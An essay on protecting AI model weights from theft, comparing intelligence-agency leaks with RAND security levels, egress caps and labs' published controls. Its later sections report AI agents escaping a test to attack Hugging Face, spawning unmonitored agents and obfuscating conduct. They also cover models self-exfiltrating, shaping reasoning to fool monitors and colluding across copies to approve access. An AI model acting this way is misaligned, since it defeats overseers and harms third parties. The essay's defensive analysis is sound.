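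A record of outgoing data is much more informative. A language model's answers are short. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a 2.1-terabyte model is as large as 350 million of them. RAND suggests automated alerts for sharp rises in outgoing data, long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. Stolen documents rarely stand out like this, because a stolen cable looks the same as one sent to a colleague.

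The records have to cover every route by which data can leave, which CENTAUR's did not. Volume is also a weaker signal of theft at a busy service. A data centre that sends out a million thousand-word answers an hour transmits as much data as the whole model in about 15 days. A theft spread over six months would add less than a tenth to each day's traffic, which an analyst could easily mistake for growth in users. The more ambitious security plans therefore cap outgoing data instead of relying on someone to notice a theft.

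### Who needs a raw copy

Thousands of NSA employees needed to read documents to do their jobs. Staff at an AI company regularly use weights but seldom need a copy of them, because they can query the model, or even train it further, through software that never exposes the weights. RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data partly for this reason.

Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is the origin of the security levels that AI companies and policymakers now discuss. Each level names the attackers a system should be able to stop and lists measures that experts thought necessary, including all those from the levels below. The measures most relevant to logging and copying are:

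| Level | Attackers | Records | Limits on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account accessed the weights, and when | Access only for relevant groups of employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Every sensitive action, in a log that nobody can edit | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated detection of unusual activity, with manual checks | Several people approve each full copy |
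| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that prevents changes to the logs | A hardware cap on everything that leaves |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | As for SL4 | An isolated network, with several people approving anything taken out |

A company worried about someone like Manning or Snowden needs at least SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own programs on the weights through a connection that limits what comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 20 may copy them. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

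Two-person control takes little staff time under these conditions. Suppose a company makes ten full copies a month and two people each spend half an hour checking every request. The checks take ten hours a month in total and cover 120 requests a year, about 1 per cent of the number handled by an administrator who reviews 50 a day.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about capping the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Whether caps are practical depends largely on the tools researchers use. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives its users the full weights, so it does not meet SL3. A company that imposed the caps before replacing this software would delay its researchers,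 who would then have good reasons to ask for exemptions, as the NSA's administrators did.

RAND considered the top level unattainable in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and they want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national effort with the same aim.

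The draft standard keeps weights in "enclaves", separate networks that each occupy a single building and run only code the company has tested and signed. Any sensitive operation on the weights needs two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. An insider then couldn't perform the operation alone just by using a colleague's password, but might be able to after obtaining the colleague's half of the key.

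### How long a theft would take

Companies that keep their weights secret usually keep the size secret too, but published models give an idea of it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters. Anyone may download this model, so nobody needs to steal it. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, it takes up 2.1 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a connection that carries a gigabit (a billion bits) per second would need

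2.1 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours

At the same speed, the 11.2 gigabytes that CENTAUR recorded in Manning's case would take 90 seconds to transfer. The table also includes a slower connection and RAND's example of a cap for SL4, which allows no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size to leave in a year, or 105 gigabytes for this model.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | Under a cap of 105 GB a year |
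|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning's cable traffic | 11.2 GB | 90 seconds | 2.5 hours | 39 days |
| The model at 2 bytes per parameter | 2.1 TB | 4.7 hours | 19 days | 20 years |
| The model at half a byte per parameter | 525 GB | 70 minutes | 5 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the half-byte version | 131 GB | 18 minutes | 29 hours | 15 months |

Without a cap, a thief could copy the full model in a few hours, so an alert at the start of the transfer would help only if somebody acted on it the same night. With the cap, even a quarterly review could catch the theft before the copy was complete. But the same cap may hardly protect documents, because it would have let all of Manning's cable traffic through in under six weeks.

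An egress limit works even if nobody reads the logs. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every attempted theft goes undetected.

The 105-gigabyte cap works out to 3.3 kilobytes a second, or roughly one thousand-word answer every two seconds from the whole installation. That might be enough for a small research team but not for a public chatbot. RAND reports a heated debate among experts about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not significantly restrict legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

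They may partly have had different uses in mind. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, and they acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers some help to companies that run public services. Ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so such a company could set a tighter limit without sending fewer answers if it compressed them.

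The best evidence from a real theft that size makes data harder to steal comes from the CIA's Vault 7 breach. The network that the thief robbed had a "Gold folder" containing the final versions of all its tools and source code. WikiLeaks claimed to have published only a small part of what it had. The CIA's task force nevertheless concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because its size, several terabytes, "made it harder to export". The task force also reasoned that the folder was better protected, and that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when the folder contained newer ones that were easier to exploit.

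This supports the size argument only modestly. The folder was also better protected, and nobody can separate the effect of that protection from the effect of its size. The agency's logs were too poor to show what the thief had tried to copy. The task force also thought the thief might have taken as much as 34 terabytes in all, so it must have considered it possible to steal several terabytes.

### Where size offers less protection

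A thief may not need all 2.1 terabytes. Models still work reasonably well with half a byte (four bits) per parameter, and companies produce such versions themselves. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* offers the company's previous large model in formats that use roughly two bytes, one byte and half a byte per parameter. RAND therefore advises companies to base their limits on no more than a tenth of the model's real size. If the smallest useful copy of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model were 131 gigabytes, a 5 per cent cap would be about 6.6 gigabytes a year.

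Smaller models are even harder to protect with limits on output. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 7 gigabytes, less than Manning's cable traffic. RAND concedes that limits on output may no longer be workable if small models become dangerous enough to need guarding.

Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* expressly excludes the insider with a USB drive, and Snowden was roughly that kind of insider. Manning would have needed about 3,000 compact discs to hold 2.1 terabytes, but one portable drive now holds that much. To guard against this, a company needs older controls, such as disabled ports, locked racks and searches at the door. At SL4, RAND would ban phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the weights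 and fill any unneeded USB ports with epoxy.

Research secrets are a different problem because they can be valuable and very small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that companies use to build better models. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A description of one might fit in a 100-kilobyte document, which would take 30 seconds to send under the 105-gigabyte cap. An employee could also remember the technique and take it to a new employer.

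An AI company's research secrets are spread across code, messages and conversations, and many people need some of them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access to only some of the secrets. The NSA faced much the same difficulty in 2013, including the conflict between secrecy and getting work done. If weights become harder to steal, thieves may target research instead.

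### How good is the analogy?

The case against drawing lessons from Manning and Snowden is that nearly everything that made documents hard to guard is different for weights. A company that copied the agencies' response to the leaks might spend heavily on monitoring what its employees read, which reveals little about the theft of weights, and neglect outside attackers. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories, only one of which covers recruiting or coercing people.

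The thief might be the AI model itself. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a form of insider threat. Prison is unlikely to deter such a model, but a cap on outgoing data would restrict it just as it restricts a human thief.

One argument for the analogy is that the agencies' failures had little to do with documents as such. A company guarding weights could just as easily have a broken log, an unreliable count of its privileged users or a workstation it overlooked when setting up monitoring. RAND describes a close equivalent of the overlooked workstation, an additional, less secure copy of the weights that makes otherwise comprehensive security useless.

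The division between insiders and outsiders is also less sharp than the opposing case suggests, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account appears in the log as that employee. Measures against insiders therefore work against many outsiders too. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders themselves were a significant risk. The new standards already borrow from the government's response to Manning. The insider-threat section of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues reproduces official guidance citing Executive Order 13587, and recommends the standards for classified systems to other organisations.

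On balance, the analogy is useful for predicting how the strongest barrier will fail, but not for deciding where to put it or what to log. Even with a hardware cap, a company still has to move full copies sometimes, for example to open a new data centre. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting these copies on encrypted physical media, because the cap would make sending them over the network far too slow. Someone would then carry the whole model out of the building on a drive with the company's permission. The company would need to know exactly who could authorise that, and in June 2013 the NSA had no reliable list of its data transfer agents.

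## What AI labs record and restrict, compared with the agencies' failures

Several AI companies have published rules for guarding their weights. Anthropic describes its rules in enough detail to compare with the agencies' record. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers a programme of more than 100 new controls, which Anthropic announced when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's scale and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. Nearly everything public about how these controls work comes from Anthropic.

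### Controls in force at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically after a limited period. NSA administrators, by contrast, kept their privileges until someone revoked them. Temporary access also makes logs easier to review, because any access to the weights outside an approved period is suspicious, whatever the employee's job.

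Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, and its systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them eventually until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being noticed. The report doesn't give a rate, so outsiders can't work out whether a theft would take hours or months. Anthropic says that setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect attacks.

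Employees' devices block software that the company hasn't approved. That rule would have kept Manning from running wget from her desktop, but it wouldn't have stopped Snowden, whose copy was on the network for legitimate use. Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, analyses them automatically and sets decoys for intruders. In October 2024 it planned to include fake model weights among the decoys. Nobody needs to open fake weights for work, so an alert from them is much less likely to be false than an alert about heavy traffic.

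The 2025 report also lists unfinished work, starting with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It doesn't say how many exceptions there were or who they covered.

### Insiders outside the policy

ASL-3 security is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It is not meant to stop "sophisticated" insiders, insiders working for a state, or state agencies that target Anthropic specifically. Despite the names, basic and sophisticated insiders differ in their access to the systems that process weights. Basic insiders have none, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access.

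Snowden would count as sophisticated by this definition, despite his simple methods, and so would Manning. The standard therefore covers employees who would have to break in to reach the weights, but not anyone whose job could give them access. The two-party rule still applies to those people, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop them.

Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it put the standard into force. Until then, its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic called the change a minor revision. I suspect the company narrowed the standard so that it could meet it, though an honest exclusion is better than a claim it couldn't support. Anthropic promised at the time to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. Fifteen months later, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *Anthropic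 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's latest safety report, that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). More than one person has to approve access to stored weights, and research computers can send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. Such a list restricts where data can go, but not how much can be sent. It would block an upload to a thief's own server, but it might not block one to an approved service where the thief also had an account.

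Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company could follow the recommendation for a model with dangerous biological knowledge and still not be secure against its own staff.

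*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. GovAI worries that some of them will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Promises for 2027

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most relevant of its own plans is to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The company calls its plans public goals, not hard commitments. As of 19 October 2026, it was aiming to reach this one by 1 January 2027. It also thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of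 large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the logs may be ready only just in time.

One of the industry recommendations is for controls that would stop even a company's chief executive and most privileged engineers from bypassing its rules on using its own models. Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if careful companies slowed down, the least careful would set the pace. That is a much better argument against pausing development than against restricting a chief executive, because such restrictions would probably do little to slow a company down.

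Anthropic listed several candidate security projects in February 2026, according to its *Previous goals*. They included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, software that learns users' habits and flags departures from them, and a trial in which nobody handled raw weights and all work went through a software interface. By April Anthropic had chosen two others, a small prototype of an isolated network and a way to verify that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Work on the rest may have continued elsewhere in the company, but the roadmap sets no deadline for it.

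### What outsiders have checked

Outside auditors have certified Anthropic's security programme against general standards such as ISO 27001. Others reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made suggestions that the company called important. But staff may not follow even a sound design. The NSA's auditors found the unlocked server racks in 2016 only by trying them. Anthropic also hires specialists to simulate attacks, but its report includes none of their results.

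Outsiders have looked more closely at other parts of Anthropic's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on nonpublic evidence and on passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its first Risk Report (February 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, checked claims about automated research, not the security of weights, but its review shows that a company can let an outsider read sensitive evidence without publishing it.

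Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has had the power to request outside review of these reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside reviewers usually get. They could fill much of the gap if their work extends to security.

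### Six failures to test for

The agencies' failures suggest specific evidence to ask a lab for:

| Agency failure | What a lab would have to show | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the records | How quickly staff responded to staged thefts they didn't know were tests | Security staff, then the board |
| Research systems had no monitoring | A list of every system that can reach weights, matched against the systems sending logs | Security staff, the safety team and an outside auditor |
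| Administrators could act alone | Unsuccessful attempts to copy weights using one person's access, including emergency access | An outside auditor |
| Nobody could count privileged users | Monthly totals taken directly from the access system | The board and an outside auditor |
| Logs didn't separate files reached from files taken | A test copy that investigators can trace from the logs alone | Security staff and an outside auditor |
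| The agency declared its own work complete | Results of a test agreed in advance and run by somebody else | The board and an outside auditor |

A lab that grants temporary access to its weights needs to count the people who have access now, those entitled to request it, and those who can approve requests. For example, five people might have access today while 300 are entitled to request it. Anthropic's 2025 report gives none of these numbers. A lab may have good reason to withhold them from the public, but not from an auditor.

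To tell whether someone took model weights or only accessed them, a lab needs records of what leaves its network and what staff write to portable drives, as well as access logs. An auditor could test these records by having someone send out a harmless file of random numbers, then asking investigators how much data left, where it went and who sent it.

Anthropic's own disclosures contain close parallels to three of the failures, although none involved stolen weights.

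In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a test environment that another company ran and had misconfigured, which gave the models internet access. The earliest incident dated from April, and the office of Rep. Casar of Texas complained in a letter to Anthropic that nobody had detected it for about three months. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

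According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests. The three serious incidents amount to about one in 47,000. That is too rare for people to find by sampling transcripts, but an automated search is well suited to the task. Anthropic says it has since introduced more thorough monitoring and new requirements for outside partners.

**Systems outside monitoring.** From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. The company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report. The CIA's development network and Snowden's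 workstation in Hawaii went unmonitored in much the same way, because they differed from the systems officials had in mind.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test its defences. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An agency's human analysts could not have reviewed so much material. However, the article doesn't mention anyone checking a sample of the exchanges Claude didn't flag, so it is unclear how many high-risk ones it might have missed.

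In a case more worrying for weights, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an open-ended job to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. The job included starting more agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The new agents ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. People noticed only because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of such computers, according to thezvi.

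Anthropic's isolated-network project was also supposed to simulate physical security. In October 2026 the company marked the project complete, saying it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", and disclosed that it had not focused on physical security. This is considerably better than the NSA's conduct because readers can compare the result with the original goal, but Anthropic still decided for itself which components were substantive.

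### Who should read the findings

Alerts about copying have to go to security staff first, since a thief with a fast connection could take a full model in hours. Other people need to see the alerts too. Nathan Laatsch worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, so a lab needs someone outside the security team to review that team's access. Jack Teixeira's unit withheld some of what it knew from security officials, which is a reason to send alerts beyond the suspect's managers.

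A safety team should see anything involving an AI agent, because a security analyst may recognise a break-in without realising that the same model is running elsewhere in the company. Records about a senior executive should go to the board's independent members. An outside auditor doesn't need to see every alert but does need to choose which ones to inspect, because a company that makes the selection will mostly show the cases it handled well.

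Employees are a further check. Anthropic gives all its full-time staff the unredacted roadmap, and in 2026 it expanded the channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy. People who work with the controls every day can readily notice if one is falsely claimed to be finished. They may also learn where the gaps are, as Snowden did, so the company accepts some risk in return for scrutiny.

Anthropic also increasingly uses Claude to read internal records. It gave one model access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the August Risk Report was candid. The model first pointed out its own conflict of interest, then criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" (as quoted by The Next Web). Anthropic published the criticism, which was useful. The conflict would be much more serious if Anthropic relied on one copy of Claude to decide whether another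 had tried to steal model weights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. These were documents, not model weights. According to the indictment in *United States v. Ding* (2024), he began in May 2022, copying text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's software monitored certain data transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files.

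Google first detected uploads by Ding in December 2023, after he had sent files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads, about nineteen months after the first one.

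Google could therefore reconstruct much of the theft from its records. The alert in early December gave the company a reason to search them, but it ran the full search only after the news from Beijing. Ding's explanation seems to have satisfied the company at first, much as Snowden's satisfied his fellow administrator. A lab could avoid this delay by automatically reviewing a user's past transfers whenever it confirms one that broke the rules.

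The badge log made it look as if Ding was at work when he was in China. Video showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building, which an investigator who checked only the log would have missed.

A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The logs helped prove the case, but the penalty had not deterred him. He had tried to stay hidden, so better monitoring might have discouraged him if he had known about it.

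### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

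OpenAI's records didn't raise an alarm in time, but they were very useful for reconstructing the incident. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Within weeks, investigators had a better count of what the agents had done than the NSA ever published for Snowden.

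An AI agent can be easier to investigate than a person because so much of its work leaves text behind. The logs of Manning's searches did not show what she was thinking, but METR could read the agents' messages and written reasoning. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This text is still the agents' own account, so investigators should check it against network records of what the agents did.

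AI labs are at a disadvantage because they can have less time to detect an attack than the agencies did. Manning and Snowden acted over months, so even a weekly review might have caught them, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. Any control that depends on a person reading a report would have to work very fast or be paired with an automatic block.

### When the insider is software

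Monitoring deters an insider by raising pC, but it is unclear what C, the loss from being identified, would be for an AI agent. A company can shut the agent down or retrain it, but there's little reason to assume that a model weighs this as an employee weighs prison. An agent may also not believe that the consequences are real. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its surroundings were real. It then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to the company's account as quoted by Rep. Casar's office, so a threat of punishment would not have helped much.

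If a model did respond to monitoring, it might learn to hide its conduct instead of changing it. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, another of its models, Anthropic acknowledged rare cases of "active obfuscation" by earlier versions. Warning people that they are being watched can deter some of them from stealing, but giving a model the same warning may show the company only how it behaves when warned.

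A company can train its AI model to have different goals, an option no agency had with Manning or Snowden. That would lower V, the value the agent places on the act. But training can also make the records less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and monitors read it for signs of bad intent. If a company rewards a model partly for this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable to the monitors. Anthropic found that the reasoning had accidentally influenced rewards in 5.1 per cent of the training episodes it examined for Mythos Preview, and thezvi reports that the company thinks this substantially harmed its ability to monitor the model through its reasoning.

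Denial doesn't depend on any of this, and an egress limit still works as long as the agent can't change it. Two-person control needs more care, because if one copy of a model requests access to the weights and another approves it, the log shows two accounts, but both copies may share the same flaw. For the most sensitive acts, at least one approval should come from a human.
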